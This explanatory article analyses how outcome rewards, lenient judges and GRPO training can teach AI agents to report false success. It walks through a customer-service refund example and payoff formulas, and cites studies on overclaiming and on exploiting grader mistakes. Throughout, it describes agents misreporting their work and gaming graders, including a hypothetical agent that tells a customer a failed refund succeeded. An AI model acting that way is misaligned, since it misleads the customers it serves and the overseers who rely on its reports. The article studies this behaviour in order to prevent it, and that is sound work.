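# How outcome rewards and judge-based graders teach agents to claim success

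## Agents, graders and the final report

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a terminal, a browser or a customer database. At the end of a run it usually writes a closing message to the person who set the task, who often has little else to judge the work by. Agents fairly often write that a task is done when it is not. Training may be part of the reason, because it relies on scores, and some scoring methods treat the agent's own account as evidence of its work.

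A simple example is customer service in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an online shop where an agent handles returns, exchanges and cancellations for a customer played by a second language model. The shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can access the databases only through fifteen tools, seven of which change records. A written policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. Refunds may go only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, and the agent should transfer the customer to a human if, and only if, it cannot handle the request itself.

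Suppose a customer of this shop wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04. The agent finds the customer's profile from a name and zip code, looks up the order, sees that its status is "delivered", and describes the refund. The customer agrees. The agent then calls the return tool with an order number, an item number and a payment ID. The payment ID doesn't match anything in the customer's profile, so the tool returns the error "payment not found" and the orders database doesn't change. The agent could look up the profile again and retry, or transfer the customer to a human. Instead, it tells the customer that the refund has gone through and the money will arrive in a few days.

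The *trajectory* of this run is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results, including the error. The *final message* is the agent's closing report to the customer. The *end state* is what the run left behind, here an order still marked "delivered". A successful return would have changed it to "return requested". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The customer can't easily tell when the final message and the end state differ. In τ-bench, the simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls or their results, which is roughly what a real customer would see in a chat window.

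The distinction between an agent's work and its report on that work is less clear for some tasks. When someone asks an agent a research question, the written answer is most of what the run produces. Even then, a sentence like "I checked all twelve sources" is a claim about the work, and it can be false even if the answer is right.

### Work done and work claimed

Whether the agent finished the task and whether it claims to have finished are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

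| | Agent claims the task is done | Agent does not claim it |
|---|---|---|
| **Task done** | Accurate report of success | Finished work that goes unreported |
| **Task not done** | False success | Honest failure, if the agent says that it failed or did not finish |

The refund run is a *false success*. If the agent had written that it could not process the refund and was passing the customer to a colleague, the same run would have been an *honest failure*. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) turned 50 honest failures into false successes by having a language model rewrite only the closing message. One agent had written that it was unable to process a refund because the refund needed manual approval. The rewritten message begins "Your refund has been processed and approved successfully." The tool calls are the same in both versions, and the customer gets no refund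 in either.

Advani searched the closing messages of 1,730 failed customer-service runs for phrases that suggest success, such as "successfully" and "has been", and phrases that suggest honest failure, such as "I cannot" and "transferred to a human". This method labelled about 36% of the runs as false successes. About a fifth of the runs contained both kinds of phrase or neither, and Advani set those aside as ambiguous. A human check of 200 labelled runs agreed with the phrase search 91.5% of the time. That is good for such a crude method, although the list for honest failure includes "shall I proceed", which is a question rather than an admission of failure.

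Agents sometimes finish a task without reporting that they have done so. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, placed agents in simulated houses with only a camera view and required each one to end with a report, which a program compared with the hidden state of the house. An agent might switch on a lamp and then keep wandering because it has not recognised that the task is over. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal state in 39.9% of episodes but both reached it and reported it correctly in only 17.4%. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal state about as often, in 40.4% of episodes, but both reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1%. Doing a task and reporting it correctly seem to be partly separate abilities.

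### False success, overclaiming and factual error

Calling a report a false success implies nothing about the agent's intent. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents on altered websites, some of which gave a forged confirmation. The page showed "Saved", or the network returned a normal success response, while the server kept the old data. An agent that then reports success is wrong about the end state but has reported what it saw. It should have checked its work by reloading the page, but calling that failure lying would be a stretch.

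The refund run is harder to excuse because the error was already in the trajectory when the agent wrote its message. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) isolate this situation in *Failure-Transparent Agents* by showing a model a request and a visibly failed tool call, then scoring what the model writes next. They also distinguish false success from what they call fabricated detail, such as a summary of an attachment that never arrived.

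*Overclaiming* differs from false success, though the two often occur in the same run. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, define it as reporting work that the agent's own trajectory shows it did not do, such as claiming to have read a file it never opened. Checking for a false success means comparing the report with the end state, while checking for an overclaim means comparing it with the trajectory. The refund run contains both faults. If the agent retried and the refund went through, but it also reported checking with the warehouse without having called any tool that could do so, its claim of success would be true and it would still have overclaimed. The forged "Saved" message produces a false success without an overclaim, because the trajectory did contain a confirmation.

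Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, collected cases in which a user challenged a coding agent's account of its work and the agent conceded the point. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. In the rest, the agent misreported something it had observed, cited evidence that did not bear on the claim, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Some of these claims contradicted the records, while others went further than the records could support, as an agent would if it claimed that a feature works because a test passed on one input.

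An ordinary factual error is about something other than the agent's own work. If the agent tells the customer that the bottle holds 750 ml when it holds a litre, the claim can be checked against the product catalogue. Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from hallucination for this reason. Hallucination is the field's usual word for invented content, which researchers judge against the input or general knowledge. Advani calls false success a kind of hallucination, but one that arises from the agent's own tool outputs and surroundings. The label matters less than the practical difference, which is that nobody can use general knowledge to check whether this refund went through.

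### How scores shape behaviour

Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for software developers, summarises the procedure as "sample, grade, update". The model attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because its outputs are partly random. A *grader*, the term for whatever does the scoring, gives each attempt a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, to make the outputs in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. This cycle repeats over many tasks. The scores must vary for training to work, and OpenAI warns that a model that always gets the lowest or highest possible score will not benefit.

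Suppose the agent attempts the refund eight times. In some attempts it retries with the right payment ID, in some it gives up and says so, and in others it gives up but claims success. Every attempt ends with a message, which is part of the model's output, just like the tool calls. When an attempt scores well, training makes that message more likely, along with everything else the model did.

Agent training often uses an *outcome reward*, a single score at the end of the run for whether the task counts as done. The score doesn't show which part of the run earned it. Smyth and colleagues point out that such a reward can therefore reinforce behaviour that nobody has checked, if it occurs in runs that score well. They rightly add that this does not in itself favour overclaiming. It could if the grader rewarded successful-looking reports even when the work behind them hadn't been done.

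### What graders read

An *end-state check* is a program that inspects the state of the environment after a run. In τ-bench, it compares the final database with the one the correct actions would produce. Yin and colleagues specify, for each task, the changes the agent must make and the data it must leave alone. If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, the agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and an unrelated message. An end-state check does not examine how the agent reached the final state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a τ-bench agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit consent, against the shop's policy, and still receive full marks.

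A *test suite* does the same job for software by running the agent's code. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issue reports in popular Python projects, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The agent's description of its fix doesn't affect the result. However, the tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

A *judge* is a language model used as a grader. The designer chooses whether it reads the final message or the whole trajectory, and whether it also gets a list of criteria, called a rubric. Some judges can open files as well. Judges can grade tasks that a simple program cannot, and Anthropic lists flexibility among their strengths. But their scores can vary from one call to the next, and someone has to calibrate them against human graders. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), on training small agents, says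 it is common in multi-step tool use to have a judge assign one number to each trajectory, and cautions that such judgments can be subjective.

A *person* can in principle read anything, and Anthropic treats human grading as the gold standard for quality, but it is slow and expensive. The people who rate agents are also not always experts with access to the logs. If the refund customer rates the conversation, the rating is based only on the messages.

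In practice, developers mix these methods. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the shop benchmark, lists five criteria a task can use. Two check the end state, one by comparing databases and the other by testing specific conditions, such as whether a phone line is connected. The other three check the trajectory: whether the expected tool calls occurred, whether the agent gave the user the required information, and whether the run's history fits a plain-language statement, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. Anthropic sketches a grader for a refund task much like the one above. It would check that the refund has gone through and that the agent verified the customer's identity, and use a judge to look for empathy and a clear explanation.

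The score then depends heavily on how the developer combines the checks. If every check must pass, an agent that never issued the refund fails, however warm its closing message. If the developer adds up weighted scores instead, a warm message can make up for some of the points lost on the missing refund.

### Three relations between reward and report

A simple way to test any grader is to keep the agent's work the same, change only the final message, and check whether the reward changes. Advani's two refund messages suit this test because they follow the same tool calls, but one admits failure and the other announces success.

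An agent's final report can raise its reward if a message announcing success scores higher. This is the natural result when a judge reads only that message, since it has nothing else to go by. A judge that sees the whole trajectory may still give the closing words too much weight. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits stated success without examining the records rewards the report rather than the work.

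*The reward ignores the report* if both messages score the same. Yin and colleagues designed their check this way, so a run passes only if the required changes reached the server, whatever the agent claims. Bluffing gains nothing under such a reward, but neither does honesty. The false success and the honest failure both get zero, and the score gives training no basis for preferring one to the other. τ-bench comes close to this arrangement without quite matching it. Its reward is a product,

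r = r_action × r_output,

in which each factor is 0 or 1. The factor r_action depends on the final database, and r_output on whether the agent's messages contain certain required facts, such as the amount of money involved. Leaving out a figure can therefore cost the agent a success. But once the refund has failed, r_action is 0, and no choice of words can lift the product above zero.

*The reward depends on whether the report matches the outcome* if an accurate report scores higher because it is accurate. Chen and colleagues' main score partly works this way, since an episode counts as a success only when the house is in the goal state and the agent's report agrees with it. An agent that finishes the task must therefore report accurately to be rewarded. But on a task such as switching on a lamp, an agent that leaves the lamp off scores zero whether it reports success or failure. Chen and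 colleagues count false reports separately, so their benchmark does distinguish the two, but a developer who trained on the main score alone would not be training agents to admit failure, because that requires an honest failure to score higher than a false success.

A reward is *report-dependent* if it changes when only the agent's report changes. Rewards from a judge that can be swayed by confident claims are report-dependent, and so are rewards for accurate reporting. On a failed run, the first kind can favor claiming success, while the second favors reporting the failure. A reward based only on the end state is not report-dependent.

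Training depends on how the grader works in practice, which may differ from what its designer intended. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a training system that scores each run with fixed rules, a rubric or both, and converts the result to 0 or 1. If a rule-based check fails to execute, a language-model judge scores the run instead. This fallback is sensible because the run would otherwise have no usable score, but it can replace a score that the final message cannot affect with one that it might, depending on what the judge reads. Checks are plausibly most likely to crash on runs that went wrong, such as those that left a file missing or a record malformed.

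## When claiming success pays more than admitting failure

After the payment error, the agent in the refund example can tell the customer that the refund went through or admit that it did not. Which message earns more depends on how the grader treats each one. Take a simple scheme in which a success claim earns 1 point if the grader accepts it and loses c points if the grader rejects it, while an admission of failure earns a fixed h points. Three more numbers complete the picture:

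- q, the chance that the work is right, given everything in the trajectory so far
- t, the chance that the grader passes work that is right
- f, the chance that the grader passes work that has failed (its false-positive rate)

A grader can accept a success claim because the work is right and passes, which happens with probability qt, or because the work has failed and passes anyway, which happens with probability (1 − q)f. The total chance of acceptance is

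A = qt + (1 − q)f.

A claim then earns 1 with probability A and loses c with probability 1 − A, so on average it earns

A − (1 − A)c = A(1 + c) − c.

An admission earns h for certain. Claiming success pays more when A(1 + c) − c is larger than h, or, rearranged, when

A > (h + c) / (1 + c).

Suppose a task has gone badly and there is only a one in ten chance that the work is right. The grader passes 95% of right work and 20% of failed work. Then q = 0.1, t = 0.95 and f = 0.2, and

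A = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.095 + 0.18 = 0.275.

An outcome reward that gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else sets both the reward for admission, h, and the penalty, c, to zero. Claiming success then earns 0.275 on average and admitting failure earns nothing, so claiming success is the better choice. If c stays at zero, admission becomes the better choice once h exceeds 0.275. If h stays at zero, it does so once c exceeds 0.275/0.725, or about 0.38. Smaller values are enough when the two are combined. With a penalty of 0.2, for example, the reward for admission only has to be just over 0.13.

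In the refund run, the error message is already in the trajectory, so q is close to zero and A is close to f. With this grader, a claim of success that the agent's own records contradict still scores 0.2 on average. A better grader lowers that average but doesn't by itself make admitting failure score higher. Even with a perfect grader, where t = 1 and f = 0, A equals q, so an agent with a one in ten chance of having succeeded expects 0.1 points for claiming success and zero for admitting failure. Exams that don't deduct marks for wrong answers encourage guessing for the same reason.

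The agent doesn't need to work out the odds for this to happen. If claiming success after doubtful work scores higher on average, training will tend to make such claims more common.

### Accepted claims and correct claims

The chance of being right affects an agent's incentive to claim success only by changing the chance of acceptance. An agent with a 27.5% chance of being right and a perfect grader has the same incentive as the agent with a 10% chance and the lenient grader, but about two thirds of the second agent's accepted claims are false.

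In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. In the terms used here, h is 0.5 and c is zero, so answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of acceptance is above one half. If the grader has the answer key, the model does best by answering when it is more likely right than wrong, which is presumably what a designer would want. But one of their judges, at its default setting, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. The models trained with that judge learned to answer everything. Llama-3.1-8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key, although the reward for "I don't know" was the same.

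*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable graders, makes the general point that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

Graders that reject correct work also distort reports. Suppose the work is right with probability 0.9, but the grader passes only 60% of right work and f is still 0.2. Then A is 0.56, so a reward of 0.6 for admitting failure would give the agent an incentive to report failure even though its work is probably right.

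*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tests a payoff rule like this most directly. In one of its tasks, a model says whether a Python function is correct. The verdict "correct" earns b points unchecked. The verdict "buggy" earns r points, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails. If the model finds such an input with probability p, then on a buggy function the honest verdict earns pr on average, while bluffing by answering "correct" earns b for certain. Bluffing therefore earns more on average when b exceeds pr. This comparison has the same form as in the refund case, although the risk now falls on the honest verdict instead of the bluff.

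Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before training, then trained models on both sides of the predicted threshold. With b at 0.3 and p at 0.735, setting r to 0.388 makes the honest verdict worth about 0.285, slightly less than the bluff. The model stopped reporting bugs altogether within 20 training steps. Raising r to 0.817 makes the honest verdict worth about 0.6, and after 100 steps the model still reported bugs in 74% of the buggy programs held back for testing. Across seven combinations of model and task, every run in which honesty had the higher expected reward ended with honest verdicts above 20%. In a logic task, some runs stayed honest even though bluffing had a slightly higher expected reward. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to the model getting better during training at producing the evidence its honest verdict needed.

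Another of their tasks, grade-school mathematics, matches the refund case more closely. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. The model is predicted to switch from answering to saying "I don't know" at a penalty of p/(1 − p), the same formula that gives 0.38 in the worked example, with p in place of A. They identify it as Chow's rule, a 1970 result on when a classifier should decline to answer. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the measured thresholds rest on one run at each end. The results are therefore decent evidence for the direction of the effect, but much weaker evidence about where the threshold would fall for a large agent on a long task.

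### The pay for doing the work

So far we have assumed that the agent has finished the work and only its message can vary. But training can also favour either trying again or stopping. Suppose more work raises the chance of being right from q0 to q1 but takes k points off the reward. This penalty could come from a deduction for long runs or a limit on computation. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), which applies economic contract theory to language models, represents effort as a budget that the agent sets.

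Take an agent that will claim success whatever happens. Its average payoff before costs is A(1 + c) − c, and A can also be written as f + q(t − f). More work changes only q, so it raises A by (q1 − q0)(t − f). Working pays when

(q1 − q0)(t − f)(1 + c) > k.

Suppose working raises the chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.6, and there is no penalty for rejected claims. If the grader passes 95% of correct work (t = 0.95) and 20% of failed work (f = 0.2), working adds 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 points to the average payoff. If the grader passes 80% of failed work, working adds only 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. An agent that loses 0.1 points for the effort should therefore work under the stricter grader and skip the work under the lenient one. The lenient grader also raises the average payoff from claiming success without the extra work from 0.275 to 0.815. Leniency thus increases the reward for false claims and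 weakens the incentive to do the work that could avoid them. A penalty for rejected claims helps with both problems, since it also multiplies the value of the work by 1 + c. A reward for admitting failure is harder to use, because if h is too high, an agent can collect it without trying.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find that the sign of t − f also decides the direction of learning. They modelled training with a grader that sometimes passes wrong solutions and sometimes fails right ones. If the grader passes right solutions more often than wrong ones, right solutions take over, and grading errors mainly slow this down. If it passes wrong solutions more often, those take over instead. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately added grading errors. As predicted, its accuracy rose when t − f was positive and fell when it was negative.

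This is reassuring about whether agents will learn to do the task, but much less so about whether they will report their failures honestly. The model of Rad and colleagues includes right and wrong solutions but no option to admit failure. A grader with t = 0.95 and f = 0.2 is easily good enough to teach an agent to do a task. But on every task the agent still can't do, the same grader gives an average reward of 0.2 for falsely claiming success and, when h is zero, no reward for honestly admitting failure.

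### When the grader ignores the report

The payoff rule assumes that an agent gives up its chance of a pass when it admits failure. Under an end-state check, it keeps that chance, because both refund messages earn A on average, whatever the value of f.

A weak test suite that passes broken code rewards bad work, but not false reports. An agent that submits the broken code with the comment "I doubt that this handles empty files" gets the same full marks as one that announces a complete fix. Grading errors reward dishonesty only if the agent's message affects the score, or if admitting failure means forfeiting the grade.

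The model of Rad and colleagues predicts that training doesn't change the probabilities of two options that always earn the same reward. If all reports after a failed run earn the same, the agent would keep writing whatever it tended to write before. That tendency would come from the text it first learned from, the example conversations its developers used, and any other training in which a person or a judge scored its messages. If most of the example conversations end with a satisfied customer, the agent may have had little practice at any other ending. The prediction is a simplification, because the same weights produce the messages after successful and failed runs, and training on the first can alter the second.

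### Moral hazard and costly verification

Economists worked out much of this for human workers and firms in the 1970s. They call the effort problem *moral hazard*, which *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines as an incentive problem that arises when an action is costly to take and others observe it imperfectly.

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) considers an employer who sees the outcome of the work but not the effort behind it. Luck also affects the outcome, so paying by results makes the worker carry some of the risk. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. The best contract would get one unit of effort from the repairman if the employer could see the effort, but it gets half a unit when the employer sees only how long the machine runs.

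Holmstrom's main result is that any additional information about the worker's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. An AI agent's trajectory is this kind of information. A log with no second attempt at the payment is evidence about how much work the agent put into the refund, though it doesn't prove that the refund failed.

One objection to carrying this over is that Holmstrom assumes a worker who dislikes risk, whereas training that maximises the average score is indifferent to it. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring a worker's actions brings no gain if the worker is indifferent to risk. However, their result covers the case in which both sides know the outcome. Such a worker can then bear the full gain or loss from the work, and so has every reason to do it properly. If the grader can't tell whether the refund exists, it can't measure that gain or loss, so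 this remedy isn't available and monitoring the trajectory becomes valuable again.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) examines the case in which only one side knows the outcome. A firm knows what its project earned, but an investor can find out only if someone pays for an audit. Townsend showed that without an audit, the firm's payment can't depend on what the firm alone knows, because the firm would report whatever made the payment smallest. The best contract with a fixed audit rule looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a set amount without being audited, unless it declares that it can't pay, in which case it is audited and pays less.

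For an agent's report, the equivalent condition is that all unchecked messages must earn the same reward. If an unchecked "done" earns more than an unchecked "failed", the agent always does better by reporting "done". In the model of personal AI agents in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), any positive bonus for claiming success without verification makes the claim optimal, whatever actually happened. In the payoff rule, this is the case t = f = 1, where a claim of success is certain to be accepted and therefore earns more than admitting failure unless the admission also earns the full point.

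Townsend's contract also suggests which claims to check on a limited budget. Its audits fall on firms that say they can't pay, because a firm gains by pretending to be poor. An agent under an outcome reward gains by pretending to have succeeded, so the checks should fall on its success claims.

Checking every claim may be too expensive, and Townsend found that random audits can leave both sides better off than a fixed audit rule. The payoff rule gives a rough idea of how many checks an agent would need. Suppose the grader checks a share v of success claims, never makes a mistake when it checks, and accepts all the others. An agent that knows it has failed gets away with a false claim with probability 1 − v, so admission pays more when

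v > (1 − h) / (1 + c).

With h and c both at zero, even checking every claim only makes the reward for falsely claiming success equal to the reward for admitting failure. With a penalty of 4 points, checking slightly more than one claim in five is enough to make admitting failure score higher on average. But real checks make mistakes, so the same penalty would also fall on agents whose good work failed the check.

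*Contracting for LLM Delegation* considers a case where the party who pays the agent also pays a fixed amount to check quality in every round, as with unit tests. This cost can make the arrangement not worth entering, but it doesn't change the best share to offer the agent.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic limit to the comparison with economics. Economic mechanisms take an agent's interests as given and arrange a particular situation so that revealing the truth serves those interests. An auction works because the winner gets the object. Training, by contrast, is meant to produce an agent that stays honest later, when no reward depends on its answer, for example when a customer asks about a refund.

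### Rewarding truth with a grader that makes mistakes

A natural remedy is to reward reports for being true. Friedl and colleagues examine when this produces honesty, which they distinguish from truthfulness. A truthful answer is true, while an honest answer is the one the agent believes is most likely to be true. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When a linesman errs and the referee repeats the call, the referee has been honest but not truthful.

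Suppose an infallible video review checks every decision a referee makes in a match, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. The referee's best policy is to give the answer they think is most likely, which is also the honest policy. Rewarding correct decisions therefore rewards honesty, even though the referee will sometimes be wrong, and nobody needs to know what the referee believed.

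Real graders make mistakes. Friedl and colleagues argue that honesty may still be the best policy if those mistakes are noise the agent can't predict, but that an agent that can learn how the mistakes arise may do better by exploiting them.

A small calculation shows how this works for a report of "done" or "not done". Let the grader reach its own verdict on the work and give 1 point if the report matches it and 0 if not. A report of "done" now earns A on average and "not done" earns 1 − A, so "done" pays when A is above one half. An honest agent would say "done" when q is above one half. If the grader makes mistakes at the same rate e in both directions, then

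A − ½ = (q − ½)(1 − 2e).

As long as e is below one half, both sides have the same sign, and the honest report earns the highest reward. The mistakes only reduce its advantage over a dishonest report.

The grader in the worked example passes 95% of successful work (t = 0.95) and 20% of failed work (f = 0.2), so it errs more often by passing failures than by rejecting successes. Saying "done" now has the higher expected reward once q passes 0.4, so an agent that thinks its work has probably failed would still gain by reporting success when q is between 0.4 and 0.5. If the grader passed 60% of failed work, "done" would have the higher expected reward for every value of q. Friedl and colleagues define mistakes as *learnable* if, somewhere in training, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. A grader that consistently favours "done" can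 meet that definition even if its individual errors are random from one run to the next.

A grader's errors do more harm when they follow a pattern, and the average error rate can hide this. Suppose the grader passes 20% of failed runs at random. With q at 0.1, "done" earns 0.275 and "not done" earns 0.725, so admitting failure is the better choice. Now suppose the grader passes every failed run on one recognisable group of tasks, such as those where it checks only a confirmation page, and no failed run on any other. If that group contains a fifth of the failed runs, the overall false-positive rate is still 20%, but "done" now earns 0.995 on those tasks, even though the work fails nine times out of ten.

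Friedl and colleagues prove a general version. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, then every agent that always maximises the training reward is dishonest, because it says what the evaluator will believe. They call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*. The theorem concerns idealised agents that answer single questions, and real training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the result describes which behaviour earns the most reward more than what any particular model will do.

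Experiments by Yue and Vance give some idea of how actual models respond. One of their graders made mistakes with no usable pattern. It accepted a wrong answer whenever a pseudorandom number computed from the question and answer fell within a fixed range, which happened for 35% of possible answers. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to training questions, but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, which is no better than chance. The models had learned which wrong answers the grader accepted for particular training questions. So models can learn to exploit even arbitrary mistakes if the grader repeats them on the same tasks.

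A judge's mistakes about a whole category of questions spread much further. One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training with this judge, the Llama model said "I don't know" to 98% of such questions it could previously answer, none of which had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked that phrase, the model answered 94% of them correctly. They also took a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did and changed only the twelve verdicts by hand, which raised the share of refusals from 5% to 90%.

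These models learned to deny knowledge they had, which is the opposite of falsely claiming success, and they were answering trivia questions rather than acting as agents. Wrong answers that a judge had accepted mostly didn't carry over to new questions, but the form of an answer did. When the grader favoured long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. An agent can write "The task is complete" in much the same way after any task, so that claim may well carry over to new tasks as length did.

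A grader that makes no mistakes in training would avoid these problems, but it still wouldn't guarantee honesty. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct, and all the labels are right. The policies "say what is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" earn identical rewards on this code. They give different answers only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Training may produce either policy unless something in the method favours one, and the developers can't tell from the rewards which one they have. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often.

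## How reinforcement learning turns the payoff into a habit

The payoffs above are averages over many runs, but each training step adjusts the agent based on only a few scored attempts at a task. A habit of claiming success therefore has to build up over many steps.

The algorithm is usually GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) calls it the predominant algorithm in recent research on training agents. An older method, PPO, trains a second model alongside the agent to estimate how well each run should score. GRPO instead runs the agent on the same task several times and uses the group's average score as the estimate. A run's *advantage* is its score minus that average. Training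 makes the agent more likely to write what it wrote in runs with a positive advantage, and less likely to write what it wrote in runs with a negative one.

With an outcome reward, every word the agent writes in a run gets the same advantage. In the refund run, that includes both the failed tool call and the cheerful message after it. Agent training usually skips the text that tools return, so the agent doesn't learn to write error messages. But the error is still in the conversation when the agent writes its closing message, so rewarding that message makes the agent more likely to announce a refund after a similar error.

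### Eight attempts at a task the agent can't do

Suppose the shop's agent tries eight times to make an exchange it can't manage, perhaps because it involves three orders and two payment methods. Every attempt fails, but the agent claims success in five and admits failure in three. A judge gives 1 to any run it accepts as complete and 0 to the rest. It accepts two of the five false claims, so the average score is 2/8, or 0.25.

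| Runs | Number | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that the judge accepts | 2 | 1 | +0.75 |
| False claims that the judge rejects | 3 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Honest failures | 3 | 0 | −0.25 |

The three honest admissions of failure are below average only because two false claims raised the average. The five claims have a total advantage of 2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the three admissions have a total advantage of −0.75. The update therefore makes the agent more likely to claim success on this task and less likely to admit failure. It has the same effect for other mixes of claims and admissions, as long as the judge accepts at least one claim and gives no reward for an admission.

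With an exact end-state check, all eight runs score zero. The average is also zero, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. But when a grader can be fooled, fooling it can be the only thing that training rewards on tasks beyond the agent's ability, because no run does the work.

Groups in which every run fails are common enough that researchers study them as a separate problem. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes exploration as the central difficulty on such tasks, because the group contains no successful run to reinforce. For an agent trained on ALFWorld, a simulated household, *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that in 42% of groups on average, every run in the group received the same score. Early in training, most of these groups contained only failures.

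*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and two universities, discards a task's attempts if they all pass or all fail, then samples more until the batch is full. With an exact check, this filter removes tasks the agent can't do. With a lenient judge, such a task can stay in the batch, because one accepted false claim makes it look like a task the agent sometimes solves.

This could happen often. The grader from the worked example passes 20% of failed work. Assuming it errs independently on each attempt, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of accepting at least one of eight failed attempts if all of them claim success. If each attempt has only a one in four chance of ending in a claim, the chance is still 34% (1 − 0.95⁸), so about a third of the hopeless tasks would push the agent towards false claims.

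### How false claims spread

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the group above, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two runs with accepted claims get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If the judge had accepted only one claim, that run would get +2.65 and the other seven −0.38. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) warns that a single lucky run can dominate its group's update in this way.

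The update from the whole group is still smaller than it would be if half the attempts had passed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that with pass-or-fail scores, the update's size depends on the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.33 when one attempt in eight passes and 0.5 when four do. Without division by the standard deviation, the same calculation gives 0.11 and 0.25. With the division, a group with one success therefore produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group's, rather than 44%.

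The formula uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish skill from luck. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, note that a lone right answer among sixteen gets 3.87 times the weight of a right answer in an evenly split group, even if the model guessed it. They think search agents are especially prone to this, because an agent can reach the right answer despite redundant or invalid searches. When they gave every right answer the same weight, a model with half a billion parameters averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics benchmarks, against 34.2% with GRPO. The gain is modest and concerns lucky guesses rather than false claims, but a false claim that the grader accepted on a hard task would get the same extra weight.

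*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied training against language-model judges and found that models began exploiting the judge only on hard prompts, where each reward carries more weight. Predicting which loophole a model would exploit first required knowing both how often the judge accepted a pattern and how often the model already produced it. A measure combining the two correctly predicted the loophole in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's false-positive rate alone did so in 6.

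An experiment in *Checking the Checkers* supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained models on arithmetic problems, using graders that wrongly accepted any answer with a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a grader without this flaw. When the grader rewarded a feature only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Agents already announce success all the time, so they would hardly need to discover that pattern.

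Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection. A type of output spreads if it scores above the average, and it spreads faster if it is already fairly common. For a choice between claiming success and admitting failure, Bottman and Oblomkov derive a formula for the average push from a group of eight, leaving out the division by the standard deviation:

push = 7 × s(1 − s) × (reward for claiming − reward for admitting),

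where s is the share of attempts that claim success. With the 20% grader and nothing for admissions, the push is 0.07 when 5% of attempts claim success, 0.35 when half do, and 0.07 again at 95%. The habit would start slowly, speed up, and slow down once nearly every attempt claims success.

By that point, few groups contain an admission of failure, so training rarely compares one with a false claim. Rad and colleagues note that this kind of training can't create behaviour the model never samples. This could make the habit hard to undo. If the developer now adds an exact check and a small reward for admitting failure, a group of eight false claims provides no training signal, because they all score zero. The correction can begin only when the model happens to sample an admission.

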